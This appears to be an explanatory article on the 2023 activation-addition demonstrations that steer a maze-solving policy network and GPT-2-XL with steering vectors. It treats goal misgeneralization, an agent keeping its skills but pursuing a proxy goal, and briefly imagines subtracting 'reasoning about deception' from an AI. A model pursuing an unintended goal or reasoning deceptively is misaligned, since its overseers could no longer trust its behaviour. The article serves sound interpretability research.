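# The 2023 LessWrong demonstrations of steering GPT-2-XL and a maze-solving network by adding activation vectors

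## The two networks and how a vector was added to each

Activation addition changes what a trained neural network does without changing its weights, the numbers that training fixes. It instead changes the activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer for each input. A researcher runs the network on two chosen inputs, called a contrast pair, and records the activations at one layer in each run. Subtracting one set from the other gives a steering vector, which the researcher adds to the activations of a later run on some other input.

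Alex Turner and several collaborators demonstrated the method in spring 2023 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked sites where AI safety researchers post work in progress. Two posts in March covered a small network that moves a mouse through mazes. The first, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, by Turner, Peli Grietzer, Ulisse Mini, Monte MacDiarmid and David Udell, introduced a "cheese vector". It came out of MATS, a mentorship programme for alignment research, in which Turner supervised Mini and Grietzer. The second, by Turner, Grietzer and Lisa Thiergart, added a "top-right vector". In May, Turner, MacDiarmid, Udell, Thiergart and Mini posted the same kind of experiment on GPT-2-XL, a language model. *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (TurnTrout, 2023), a sequence dated 20 April and published under Turner's forum name, collects the maze work along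 with a post of predictions and one of behavioural statistics.

Both lines of work later became papers, which give some details more exactly than the posts. The technique was called "algebraic value editing" in March and "activation addition" by May.

### The maze network

Turner's team took the already trained mouse from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021). They use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent meets conditions unlike those of its training and keeps its skills, but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. To produce such a case on purpose, they needed a training environment in which the intended goal and a simpler stand-in nearly always coincide. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the idea of using a navigation task with a location as the stand-in to Hubinger in 2019.

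The task is a modified version of Maze, one of the games in OpenAI's Procgen suite, which generates a new level for each episode. A mouse starts in the bottom-left corner and must reach a piece of cheese. In the original game the cheese can be anywhere. Langosco and colleagues confined it to the top right during training, then tested the agent with the cheese placed at random. In the simplest version, where the cheese was always exactly in the corner during training, the trained agent ignored cheese placed elsewhere and went to the corner.

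Turner's team chose a network with a slightly looser training regime. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes fifteen networks, where network *n* was trained with cheese in a random free square of the top-right *n* × *n* region, and mainly studies the one with *n* = 5. With *n* = 1, a network can collect every reward by heading for the corner, without responding to the cheese. With *n* = 5, heading for the corner brings the mouse close, but the last few steps still depend on where the cheese is. So "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right" earned almost the same reward in training, and there was reason to expect traces of both in the trained network.

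Training used proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on 100,000 generated levels over 200 million time steps. Reaching the cheese ended the episode and gave a reward of 10. (The reward is listed as 1 in the second maze post, but as 10 in the first post and the paper.) The mazes range from 3 × 3 squares to 25 × 25, and the smaller ones are padded with walls. They have no loops, so there is only one route between any two squares without backtracking.

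The network is a policy, which maps what the agent observes to probabilities over its actions. It takes in the whole maze as a 64 × 64 colour image and has no memory of earlier moves. The mouse can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. The final layer has fifteen outputs for these five actions because Langosco and colleagues used one architecture for several games. Three outputs mean left, three mean right, one means up, one means down, and the other seven mean doing nothing.

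The maze-solving network has fifteen convolutional layers between the image and the action. A convolutional layer slides a small filter over a grid and computes each output number from a small neighbourhood of that grid. The layers form three large blocks. Each begins with a convolution and a pooling step that shrinks the grid, followed by two "residual blocks", pairs of convolutions whose output the network adds back to their input. Turner's team edited the activations roughly halfway through the network, after the first residual block of the second large block. The activations there form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid whose positions correspond roughly to places in the image. A steering vector for this network therefore contains 32,768 numbers, one for each activation.

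Information from any one part of the image has not spread far by this layer. Cheese in the top-left corner can affect only 25 of the 256 activations in a channel, and cheese in the middle can affect 100. A difference between two runs at this layer can therefore contain a good deal of information about where something is, which affects how to interpret the cheese vector.

The maze-solving network has 3.5 million parameters, according to both maze posts and the paper by Mini and colleagues. The May post mentions 3.7 million in passing, but the lower figure is better supported, and the difference doesn't affect the experiments.

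### GPT-2-XL

GPT-2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, about 400 times as many parameters as the maze network. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. It repeats this step to produce a completion, the text that follows a prompt.

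GPT-2-XL keeps a running vector of 1,600 numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer reads these vectors and adds to them. The attention mechanism in each layer carries information only from earlier positions to later ones, so the stream at the third token can draw on the first and second tokens but not the fourth. After the last layer, the model uses the stream at the final position to compute the probabilities for the next token.

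An edit to the residual stream at an early position can influence the text generated after the prompt, because attention in the remaining layers carries its effects to later positions. In these demonstrations, every GPT-2-XL input begins with the same marker token. That token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so the residual stream at position 0 is identical for every prompt.

The maze network has no residual stream running from bottom to top. Its residual additions happen inside blocks, with pooling and further convolutions between them. Turner gave this as one reason the maze results puzzled him, because he saw no obvious guarantee that activations from different inputs would add and subtract sensibly in that network.

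### The common formula

For either network, write *h*(*x*) for the activations at the chosen layer when the input is *x*. The edit replaces them with

*h*′(*x*) = *h*(*x*) + *c* × [*h*(*A*) − *h*(*B*)]

and the network then completes its computation as usual. *A* and *B* are the contrast pair. The number *c* is the coefficient, which sets the strength of the edit and, if negative, turns addition into subtraction. The injection layer is the layer before which the addition takes place.

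For the cheese vector, *A* is a maze with its cheese and *B* is the same maze without it, with the mouse on its starting square in both. The experimenters used *c* = −1 to weaken the mouse's tendency to go to the cheese. They computed the vector once for each maze and applied it at every move, which in effect gave one layer of the network an extra constant term. Mini and colleagues tuned the coefficients of both maze vectors and found that plain addition or subtraction worked best.

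At first sight the subtraction looks trivial. Take the activations with cheese, subtract the difference that the cheese makes, and what remains is the activations without cheese. On the starting square that is exactly right:

*h*(*A*) − [*h*(*A*) − *h*(*B*)] = *h*(*B*)

But the activations change as the mouse moves, because its position is part of the image. Turner's team illustrated this with an imaginary network that has two activations. Their values are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, so the cheese vector is (1, 1). If the mouse later stands somewhere else and the normal activations there are (0, 0), subtracting the cheese vector makes them (−1, −1). The network would not necessarily produce those values in a maze without cheese, so experiments are needed to find out whether it then behaves as though the cheese were gone.

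Turner based the top-right vector on an observation by Grietzer. The highest, rightmost square that the mouse can reach is not always in the corner of the image, and the closer that square is to the corner, the more the mouse tends to go there. Turner therefore used a maze with a corridor opened up to the corner as input *A* and the original maze as input *B*, with the cheese and the mouse in the same places in both. The coefficient is positive. The formula printed by Mini and colleagues instead subtracts the altered maze from the original, and its altered maze has no cheese. That is hard to reconcile with a vector whose *addition* draws the mouse to the corner, so the post's description is probably correct.

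GPT-2-XL takes text as input, so adding a vector also requires deciding which token's activations to add at which position. The May post illustrates this with a simplified example in which each residual stream is a single number instead of 1,600. The prompt "I love dogs" has four positions, counting the opening marker. Just before layer 6, the streams for "I", "love" and "dogs" hold 20, 35 and 5. The model is then run separately on " wedding", which has two positions, the marker and the word, and their streams hold −10 and 36 just before layer 6. These two numbers are the steering vector.

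Steering involves running the model on "I love dogs" up to layer 6, adding −10 at position 0 and 36 at position 1, and then continuing the run. The stream for "I" goes from 20 to 56. The streams for "love" and "dogs" are still 35 and 5 at this stage, but the later layers compute on a changed input, so the next-token probabilities shift. With a coefficient of 2, the additions would be −20 and 72. The space before " wedding" is deliberate because GPT-2's tokenizer, the program that splits the text, usually attaches a space to the front of a word. For example, " weddings" is one token, while "Weddings" is split into "W", "edd" and "ings".

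This first example has no *B*. The researchers preferred to use a pair because, in their experience, the model stayed more coherent when they also subtracted something, even just a space. For their best-known vector, they used "Love" and "Hate" with injection layer 6 and coefficient 5, and applied it to the prompt "I hate you because". The tokenizer treats "Love" as one token but splits "Hate" into two, "H" and "ate". Without a correction, the edit at position 2 would subtract five times the activations for "ate" and add nothing to balance them. The researchers therefore padded "Love" with a space so that both inputs covered the same positions.

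| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | opening marker | I | hate | you | because |
| Added, times 5 | opening marker | Love | (space) | – | – |
| Subtracted, times 5 | opening marker | H | ate | – | – |
| Net change | zero | 5 × (Love − H) | 5 × (space − ate) | none | none |

The words in the last row stand for the streams at those tokens just before layer 6. Position 0 cancels to zero because the marker's stream is the same in both runs. This leaves two vectors of 1,600 numbers each, one added to the stream for "I" and the other to the stream for "hate".

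The subtraction is only loosely "Love minus Hate". Attention runs only forwards, so the stream at "H" contains no information about the "ate" that follows, and the model can represent the whole word "Hate" only at position 2. The authors also pointed out that the stream at the padding space can hold information from the "Love" before it. They chose the padding by trial and error. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), the later paper on the method, likewise recommends padding the shorter input on the right with whitespace because it works well in practice.

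Steering vectors are usually shorter than the prompt, so the experimenter must also choose where in the prompt to add them. The May post mostly added them at the front, and the later paper made that the fixed position. According to *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, additions further along the prompt steer more strongly, but changing the very last position reliably breaks the syntax. The model predicts the first new token from that position and may have too little computation left to absorb the change.

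Ordinary prompting fits the same formula. If the streams hold only zeros before the first layer, adding a prompt's token embeddings (the vectors that the model looks up for each token) with a coefficient of 1 is the same as giving the model the prompt. Activation addition extends prompting because it can also act at deeper layers and use coefficients such as 5 or −5, which no sequence of tokens can express directly.

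### Why the authors wanted to edit activations

The mouse is a harmless example of a problem that worried Turner's team in larger systems. A network can earn full reward in training and still learn a goal its designers didn't intend. The usual remedy is more training on better examples, which takes time and data and may again teach the network a proxy for the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues needed about 30 GPU-hours for each training run, whereas computing a cheese vector takes two passes through the network. Others had steered language models by adding vectors, but they had found those vectors by numerical optimization. Turner's team wanted to see how well subtraction alone would work.

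Their larger hope was to change a network's goals this way. In what he called the algebraic value-editing conjecture, Turner proposed that techniques this simple could "deeply modify a range of alignment-relevant model properties, without retraining the model". As an analogy, he imagined recording a person's brain activity while they watch television and smell a doughnut, recording it again without the doughnut, and adding the difference to their brain activity later, at work. If the person then wanted doughnuts, that would be a remarkable degree of control. A vector for niceness might not require a situation in which the person wants to be nice, since two situations that differ in how strongly they resist the idea could be enough, given a large coefficient. He also imagined subtracting "reasoning about deception" from an AI. If such vectors combined without interfering, *n* of them would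 give 2ⁿ possible settings just from including or omitting each one. Turner presented all this as speculation and said he did not understand why the method worked in mazes.

Shard theory, a hypothesis about how trained agents come to have goals, led to the expectation that activations were the right place to intervene. It holds that a trained agent has a collection of influences on its decisions ("shards") rather than a single overarching objective, and that each shard grows stronger or weaker with the context. If so, the goal an agent pursues at a given moment depends partly on its current situation, which a network represents in its activations.

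On this view, the mouse would have something like a cheese shard and a top-right shard. An edit could shift the balance between them without changing the weights, but it could not add a goal that training had not put there. The May post lists three conditions for a helpfulness vector to work, which also apply to vectors for other goals. First, the weights must already contain machinery for being helpful. Second, some direction in activation space must engage that machinery without disrupting much else. Third, there must be a pair of inputs whose activations differ mainly along that direction. Turner thought that shard theory made the second condition likely, and the third likely given the second, but he had no way to predict which pairs of inputs would work.

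## Maze runs with the cheese vector and the top-right vector

Subtracting the cheese vector is certain to reproduce the no-cheese activations only when the mouse is on its starting square, so the experimenters had to test its effect on all the other squares. To decide where in the network to subtract it, Turner tried every available layer and kept the one that looked interesting, which was about halfway through.

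### Reading the arrow diagrams

Watching the mouse run is a poor way to judge an edit because each move is sampled from the policy's probabilities, so two runs in the same maze can differ even without an edit. Mini and colleagues therefore plotted the policy across the whole maze. They placed the mouse on each free square in turn, ran the network, and drew an arrow with horizontal component P(right) − P(left) and vertical component P(up) − P(down). In their example, the probabilities are 0.7 for right, 0.1 for left, 0.03 for up, 0.07 for down and 0.1 for staying put, which gives the arrow (0.6, −0.04). This arrow is long and points almost exactly right.

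An arrow compresses five probabilities into two numbers, so some information is lost. If a square has no visible arrow, the mouse may be certain to stay there, or it may be equally likely to go left or right.

To show the effect of an edit, the team put three diagrams side by side: the original arrows, the arrows after the edit, and the difference between them at every square. The difference arrows are easy to misread because they can point away from the cheese even when the mouse doesn't avoid it. Suppose the cheese is to the left, and the mouse originally goes left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.1. If an edit makes both probabilities 0.45, the mouse no longer prefers either direction, but the difference arrow points right with a length of 0.7. Only the middle diagram shows whether the mouse now avoids the cheese. The diagrams also give every square equal prominence, including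 squares that the mouse would hardly ever reach from its starting corner.

### Subtracting the cheese vector

The team's main illustration was maze 54, which the game generates from seed 54. In the original diagram, the arrows lead to cheese in the bottom right. The team computed this maze's cheese vector and subtracted it with the mouse on each square in turn. In the middle diagram, the arrows no longer lead to the cheese, and in the third they point away from it. The team introduced maze 54 as a case where the subtraction is very effective, so we can't infer from it how well the edit works in an ordinary maze.

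The quantitative test used mazes 0 to 99, which were consecutive seeds not chosen for effect. It measured the probability, at the decision square, of the action that leads towards the cheese. Subtracting each maze's own cheese vector lowered the median of this probability from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of turning towards the top-right corner rose greatly, while the probability of anything else, such as standing still or going back, hardly changed. The probability of heading for the cheese rose noticeably only in maze 16, by 0.005.

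This result is the best evidence in the maze work that a steering vector changes behaviour. Turner's search over layers could have made a weak effect look stronger, but it is very unlikely to have produced such a large drop in a median over 100 mazes. However, the measure covers only one move on one square, not how many rollouts ended at the cheese. It also applies only in mazes where the two paths diverge. When Mini and colleagues sampled 10,000 mazes for a separate analysis, they kept 5,239 after discarding those without a decision square and those with cheese in the training corner.

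The team worried that the cheese vector was just damaging the network, since a confused mouse would also miss the cheese more often. As a control, they added random numbers of about the same size as the vector's entries. These made the policy somewhat incoherent, with short arrows pointing in all directions, whereas with the cheese vector the mouse still finds its way through the maze. The published control is a diagram of a single maze, and it may have been too easy to pass. A cheese vector is zero wherever the cheese has no influence, which at this layer is most of the grid. Random numbers spread over the whole grid would also disturb the activations that respond to walls and to the mouse, and the post doesn't specify whether the team added the numbers only around the cheese.

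A more informative comparison is with a maze that has no cheese. Subtracting the cheese vector gave practically the same arrows as removing the cheese from the image in mazes 0 and 12, but not in maze 7. Mini and colleagues concluded that hiding the cheese is an important approximation to what the subtraction does, with exceptions in a few mazes.

Some of this agreement follows from the architecture, because each activation at this layer depends on a limited patch of the image. If an activation's patch does not contain the cheese, the activation already has its no-cheese value, and the corresponding entry of the cheese vector is zero. If the patch contains the cheese but neither the mouse's starting square nor its present one, the mouse's movement cannot have changed the activation, so subtracting the cheese vector gives exactly its no-cheese value. The subtraction must therefore hide the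 cheese exactly when the mouse is far from the cheese and also started far from it. The experiments were informative about the squares nearer the cheese, and about small mazes, where everything is close together. Maze 7 is a simple U-shaped maze, which fits this explanation.

One reader of the first post made a similar argument from the pixels. Subtracting the cheese from the input image removes it, so the reader expected the method to work at almost any layer before the network starts to plan its moves. Turner, answering a different reader, recalled that only the chosen layer had given good results, though he had not checked recently. For earlier layers, this is hard to reconcile with the argument above, because the patches there are even smaller. Perhaps some of the layers he tried lie inside residual blocks, where an edit does not change the copy of the input that bypasses them.

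### Adding the top-right vector

A colleague told Turner that a single successful vector might be a fluke of this network, since there should be more than one vector in the maze environment if the general conjecture were true. Turner agreed and decided he would become much more pessimistic if he couldn't find another within a day. He had already failed to find any in January. This time he thought for five minutes and tried his first idea, which he had given a 30% chance of working, and it worked. The January failures are worth recording because Mini and colleagues mention "a few" vectors that did nothing but don't describe them. The top-right vector was at least added at the layer already chosen for the cheese vector.

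The corridor that Turner opened to the corner for the contrast pair has to connect with the rest of the maze. He found that an empty square there was not enough if the mouse could not reach it.

Turner's main example was maze 0, where the unedited mouse often goes to neither the cheese nor the top-right corner and settles in a dead end on the right, well below the top. After he added the top-right vector with a coefficient of 1, the arrows led up to the corner, with most of the change in the upper right quarter of the maze. In maze 2 the mouse became much more likely to reach the corner, and in maze 22 it turned towards the top right instead of entering a dead end. The vector had no effect in maze 1, which is small. Turner found that the vector usually, but not always, had less effect in smaller mazes, and he did not know why. All four mazes are examples he chose to show.

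To measure the average effect of the top-right vector, Mini and colleagues again used the decision squares of 100 mazes. Adding the vector raised the probability of the action that leads towards the corner. They described the effect as strong but published it only as a plot, with no median or other summary figure in the text, so it is hard to compare with the drop from 0.81 to 0.03 for the cheese vector.

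The average over decision squares also can't show whether the top-right vector attracts the mouse to the corner or only deters it from going to the cheese. The mouse has two main options at these squares, so anything that makes one less likely makes the other more likely. Subtracting the cheese vector, for example, also raises the probability of heading for the corner. The diagram of maze 0 helps distinguish the two explanations, because the arrows also change far beyond the fork, on squares where the mouse is choosing between the corner and a dead end. But a diagram of one maze can't show how common this effect is, and the average measures only the choice between the cheese and the corner.

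This sort of gap had already misled the team. They expected the network to have a cheese goal and a top-right goal, and for a time they dismissed mazes like number 0 as exceptions. A score with only two destinations can't record that the mouse went to a third, so they had to look at individual mazes to correct the mistake. But individual mazes can also mislead. In a footnote to their gallery of unedited mazes, Mini and colleagues called the selection "somewhat slanted" because they had picked mazes in which the mouse competently pursued either the cheese or the corner.

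The diagrams are stronger evidence than hand-picked rollouts would have been, because a diagram covers every square and doesn't depend on which moves happen to be sampled. With rollouts, the experimenters could have chosen a lucky run as well as a favourable maze. The best evidence for the top-right vector would have been a count of where the edited mouse ends up over many mazes and many rollouts. A reader of the first post proposed a similar measure for a related experiment, which was to calculate from the action probabilities where the mouse would spend its time in the long run, so that a large change on an important square isn't lost among small changes elsewhere.

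### Why the vectors do not work like a dial

The team began with the idea that a steering vector changes the strength of a goal, with a positive coefficient strengthening it and a negative one weakening it. They supposed that the cheese vector carried a general motivation to get cheese. They tested each vector with both positive and negative coefficients.

| Edit | Decision squares of 100 mazes | Individual mazes |
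|---|---|---|
| Subtract cheese vector | Median probability of heading for the cheese falls from 0.81 to 0.03 | Maze 54: the mouse ignores the cheese |
| Add cheese vector | Almost no change | – |
| Add top-right vector | Probability of heading for the corner rises (no summary figure) | Mazes 0, 2 and 22: clear shift to the top right; maze 1: none |
| Subtract top-right vector | No fall in the probability of heading for the corner | Mazes 0 and 2: almost no change |

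The cheese vector works only when subtracted, and the top-right vector works only when added. If the cheese vector controlled how strongly the mouse seeks cheese, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more.

Lack of room for an increase cannot fully explain why adding the cheese vector failed. A median of 0.81 leaves little room in many mazes, but the unedited mouse reaches the cheese in only about 71% of the mazes that Mini and colleagues analysed. The other mazes left ample room for an increase, and adding the vector should have produced one there if it controlled cheese-seeking in both directions.

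Increasing the top-right vector's coefficient strengthened its effect up to 1, but changed little beyond that until the policy broke down. In maze 0, Turner found minor effects at a coefficient of 0.5 and a strong pull to the corner at 1. At 5, the main change was still that the mouse went up instead of down in the right-most column. At 10, its behaviour remained roughly sensible. At 20, the policy broke down, and the mouse became more likely to go down or left wherever it stood. Turner nevertheless concluded that the attraction was "highly algebraically modifiable", and recommended adding the vector once or twice for a stronger pull. There is little evidence that going beyond 1 helps, since Mini and colleagues gained nothing appreciable from tuning the coefficients.

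Grietzer suggested that the cheese vector changes whether the network detects cheese at a particular place. On this view, subtracting the vector removes an existing signal, while adding it strengthens a signal that was already clear enough, so the mouse behaves as before. A reader extended the idea to the top-right vector and proposed that adding it makes the network detect a path to the corner where there is none, but that when it is subtracted, there is no such path to remove. The same idea accounts for all four rows of the table.

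Another reader was not convinced, arguing that if the network uses the apparent path to compute a general pull towards the top right, then subtracting a vector that captured this pull should reduce it whether or not there is a path. The two readers therefore disagreed about what the vector contains at this layer. The second reader suggested looking for a top-right vector in a later layer, where the network might represent the pull itself and the asymmetry might weaken. A larger dispute, which also involves experiments on single channels, is about whether edits of this kind change what the mouse wants or what it believes.

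A different proposal from the comments relied on the ReLU, a standard operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. If an activation is 0.5, subtracting either 1 or 2 makes it negative, and the ReLU then turns it into 0. Strengthening an edit can therefore stop having any further effect past some point. This may well contribute to the plateaus, but a ReLU flattens changes in the negative direction, so it doesn't directly explain why *adding* the cheese vector should do nothing. The next residual block also starts with a ReLU, but Mini and colleagues pointed out that the block adds its unaltered input to its output, so negative values can still reach the convolution that follows.

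Turner wrote that he wished he knew why subtracting the top-right vector failed. One reader proposed a test that involves adding *t* times the vector, varying *t* smoothly through zero, and recording how the output of the next few layers changes. If the response bends sharply near zero, the cause is close to the point of injection, and otherwise it is later in the network.

### Transfer to other mazes and other networks

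A cheese vector taken from one maze usually does nothing in another. The vector from maze 0 had no visible effect in maze 3, but it worked in maze 795, which has different walls in a different colour but has its cheese at the same place in the image. Mini and colleagues estimated from diagrams, without a count, that the vector still works if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. This is further evidence against the vector controlling a general motivation to get cheese, since such a motivation should not depend on where the cheese is. The limited patches would also lead us to expect this result, because the vector is zero except around the original cheese and so alters the wrong part of the grid when the cheese is elsewhere.

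The top-right vector transferred more widely. The vector from maze 0 brought the mouse to the corner when added in maze 2. In maze 28, the same vector made the mouse tend to go up and then right, but the mouse didn't quite reach the corner. A vector from the small maze 1 sent the mouse competently to the middle of the larger maze 60.

Turner found the transfer puzzling because he expected information about the corner to be mixed up with information about the walls. But the two mazes in the contrast pair differ only in the corridor, so the subtraction cancels every activation whose patch misses the corridor, which removes most of the wall layout. The remaining activations concern one region of the image, and in large mazes the top-right corner is always in roughly the same region. This may also explain the odd result in maze 60, where the mouse goes purposefully to the wrong place. The padding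 leaves a small maze in the middle of the image, so the "top right" of maze 1 is near the centre of a larger maze. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

Turner also repeated the cheese experiment on the other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, computing new cheese vectors for each one. He had avoided looking at these networks beforehand, and registered an 80% probability that the technique would obviously work on at least 7 of the other 14. He would count it as working if, in mazes where the mouse goes to the cheese, subtracting the vector substantially reduced the number of arrows pointing to the cheese.

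By that criterion it worked on nearly all of them. The network trained with cheese always in the exact corner never goes out of its way for cheese, so there was nothing to subtract. The network trained on a 2 × 2 region rarely does so, which made its result ambiguous. Turner illustrated that result with maze 16 because the network ignores the cheese in maze 0. The result for the 14 × 14 network was less clean, and he thought a smaller coefficient might work better. With the 6 × 6 network, *adding* the cheese vector in maze 0 did increase cheese-seeking, so the asymmetry between adding and subtracting doesn't always hold, even among networks of identical design.

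Because Turner committed to a threshold in his forecast before looking, this is a better test than more successful examples would have been, but he still judged the results by eye. The plots of averages in his notebook used stored data from the original 5 × 5 network and did not update when he loaded a different one, so the other networks have no figure comparable to the fall from 0.81 to 0.03. All fifteen networks also share one architecture and one task. Wei, who was not on the team, trained an agent in Minigrid, another grid environment, to try the idea with a "key vector", but *The Algebraic Value-Editing Conjecture in Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists replicating the results there as future work.

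### Both vectors at once

Turner subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector in the same run to test whether the two edits interfere. If edits interfere, a researcher can't combine them to build up a desired behaviour. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner, and Turner described the effects as roughly additive. Mini and colleagues illustrated the combination with diagrams of a single maze and claimed only that the two vectors "sometimes" do not interfere destructively.

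The choice of vectors made success more likely. One mostly alters activations around the cheese and the other mostly those around the corner, so their changes barely overlap when the cheese is far from the corner. The two edits also favour the same path at the decision square. Vectors that acted on the same region, or pulled the mouse in opposite directions, would have been a harder test.

"Additive" has a precise meaning that a diagram can't check. A reader wrote it out: let *D*(*s*, *t*) be the change in the network's output when *s* times the cheese vector and *t* times the top-right vector are added together. The effects are additive if

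*D*(*s*, *t*) = *D*(*s*, 0) + *D*(0, *t*)

The equation cannot hold for probabilities in general. If subtracting the cheese vector has already lowered the probability of heading for the cheese to 0.03, the top-right vector can lower it by at most another 0.03, even if it would have lowered it by more on its own. A fair test would use the network's raw outputs, before they are converted into probabilities, over a range of *s* and *t*. The reader was especially curious about what happens at zero, where each vector seems to stop working abruptly as its coefficient changes sign.

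## Whether the maze edits changed a goal or a belief

In the summary of the first post, Turner's team claimed that the maze edits modified the network's goals while it was running, and that they had found a "motivational API", a place where an outsider can set what the mouse pursues. The cheese vector is weak evidence that the edits changed goals, because subtracting it mostly has the same effect as hiding the cheese. Experiments on individual channels at the same layer are more relevant, because in those the team sent the mouse to places of their choosing.

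### Channels that track the cheese

The cheese vector covers all 128 channels at its layer, so its success doesn't show which of them matter. To find out, Mini built a maze editor and Turner built a display of the activations that updated with each edit. Grietzer looked through the channels that the cheese vector affected and noticed channel 55, which has positive values around the cheese and negative values elsewhere. If the cheese moves left in the image, the positive patch does too.

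Grietzer then set all of channel 55 to zero in dozens of mazes. The mouse became slightly but reliably less drawn to the cheese, and he saw no other change in its behaviour. He and Turner looked through all 128 channels by eye and picked out eleven that follow the cheese (7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113). The other ten still carry similar information when channel 55 is zero, which may explain why the effect was so small.

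### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

Turner guessed that if he moved the positive values in channel 55, the mouse would follow them. He tried this before writing down a prediction. The edit sets one activation in the channel to +5.5 on every move and leaves the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. That is about nine times the channel's values near real cheese, which are around 0.6. The team chose a high value because it worked better, and Mini and colleagues tuned it by hand on maze 0.

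The channel is a 16 × 16 grid and the maze is a 25 × 25 grid, so an activation doesn't correspond to exactly one square. Mini and colleagues scaled one grid onto the other to work out which part of the maze an activation represents. With the edit, the mouse often goes there and ignores the real cheese.

The first post opened with an animation of this edit. According to its caption, the animation was "selected to look cool", the technique takes some effort, and some targets are harder to reach than others. In maze 0, the edit worked reliably for targets in the top half and less well for targets in the bottom half. The same pattern seemed to hold in other mazes.

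The team also posted the first three mazes they generated at random, without selecting for good results, and this time edited all eleven channels together. They could not redirect the mouse well in one of the three. When a reader asked how often the team could send the mouse to particular corners of the largest mazes, one team member guessed 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, but had not calculated the rates.

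In another version of the edit, the team replaced all 256 values in channel 55, setting one position to the target value and the rest to −0.2, a typical negative value for the channel. The mouse went to the target about as readily as before. The real cheese attracted it slightly less, which makes sense because the replacement also erases the channel's response to the real cheese. The team concluded that the channel affects behaviour mainly through its positive values.

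### Swapping channel values between mazes

An activation of 5.5 is far outside the channel's normal range, so the mouse's response to it may not show what the channel usually does. The team therefore ran a second kind of test, using only values that the network had computed itself. They hypothesized that the eleven channels affect the mouse's actions only by passing on the position of the cheese.

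They took one maze and generated another with different walls but the cheese in the same place. They ran the network on the second maze and recorded the values of the eleven channels. Then they ran it on the first maze, with the mouse on each square in turn, and overwrote those channels with the recorded values. If the hypothesis is right, this should hardly change the mouse's behaviour. If the second maze instead has its cheese elsewhere, the mouse should behave as though the cheese had moved there.

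The arrow diagrams mostly looked as the team expected. The averages over 30 mazes were less clear:

| Average change in action probabilities | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a different place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, picked at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese matters when the cheese channels are swapped but not when the random ones are, as the hypothesis predicts. But the figures were weaker than Turner would have expected if the hypothesis were true. Even with the cheese in the same place, swapping the cheese channels disturbed the policy more than swapping the random ones. The team suspected they had picked channels with an unusually large influence on the actions. A large change at one important fork can also have little effect on the average.

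Mini and colleagues later repeated the test at the decision squares of 200 mazes. The swap changed the most likely action in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. This is much better evidence that the channels carry the cheese's position. The 11% suggests they also carry something else, as Mini and colleagues acknowledged.

The 40% is harder to judge. We shouldn't expect 100% even if the hypothesis is exactly right, because the new position may lie down the same path as the old one, or in a part of the maze where the mouse would ignore real cheese too. The obvious comparison is how often the action changes when the experimenters move the cheese in the image, but Mini and colleagues did not report this.

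### How far the redirection reaches

The March post had no measure of how well the single-activation edit works across a maze. Mini and colleagues supplied one, which they called the normalized path probability. For a target *t* moves from the start, they multiplied the probabilities of the *t* correct moves and took the *t*-th root:

*P* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ)^(1/*t*)

This is an average probability per move, so a distant target doesn't get a low score just because it is distant. They used the first 100 mazes, removed the cheese, and aimed the edit at each free square in turn. They tested three edits:

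| Channels edited | Value set in each | Average score, 13 × 13 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 55 | 5.5 | 0.647 |
| The seven most effective channels | 2.3 | Between the other two (plot only) |
| All eleven cheese channels | 1.0 | 0.695 |

Readers can easily mistake these scores for success rates. If the mouse makes the correct move with probability 0.647 at each of ten steps, it has only about a 1.3% chance of making all ten correctly. With 0.695, the chance is about 2.6%. The mouse can still reach the target after a pause or a wrong turn, so the share of runs that end there could be much higher, but that share can't be calculated from these scores.

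The score depends heavily on how far the target is from the route between the starting corner and the top-right corner. With the seven-channel edit, it is about 0.9 for targets on that route, falls below 0.3 at a distance of 25 steps, and levels off at around 0.2. The mouse tends to take that route even without an edit, which explains much of the high scores near it. Mini and colleagues therefore also divided each score by the unedited policy's score. This ratio peaks at about 5 for targets near the route and then declines, but stays above 1. On average, then, the edit makes the mouse more likely to go even to remote targets, though a score of 0.2 still means that it will almost never go straight there.

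Scores also fall as mazes get larger, although the network seemed easiest to redirect in the largest of the March post's three random mazes.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues inferred that the network must also track cheese outside the eleven channels. That is plausible, but some of the gap may arise because the edits only crudely imitate the normal signal. They alter one value per channel, whereas real cheese produces a patch of positive values.

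### The objection that channel 55 holds a belief

A reader of the first post asked why the team treated channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it might encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. The reader argued that moving the cheese should change the mouse's belief about its location rather than its motivation, and channel 55 does change when the cheese moves.

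Suppose first that "motivation" means how strongly the mouse wants cheese, wherever the cheese happens to be. The two readings then predict different results:

| Experiment | If the channels record where the cheese is | If they set how much the mouse wants cheese | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a high value elsewhere in channel 55 | The mouse goes to that place | The mouse pursues the real cheese more | It often goes to that place |
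| Swap in values from a maze with cheese elsewhere | The mouse acts as if the cheese had moved | Its target stays the same | The most likely action changes in 40% of cases |
| Subtract a cheese vector from a maze with cheese elsewhere | No effect | The mouse pursues the real cheese less | Usually no effect |

The results favour the belief reading in all three cases, and so do the edits' failures. When Mini and colleagues swapped in channel values from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right, and it often ignores real cheese in such places too. If the edit had given the mouse a new goal of reaching the chosen square, there would be no particular reason for it to fail in the same places.

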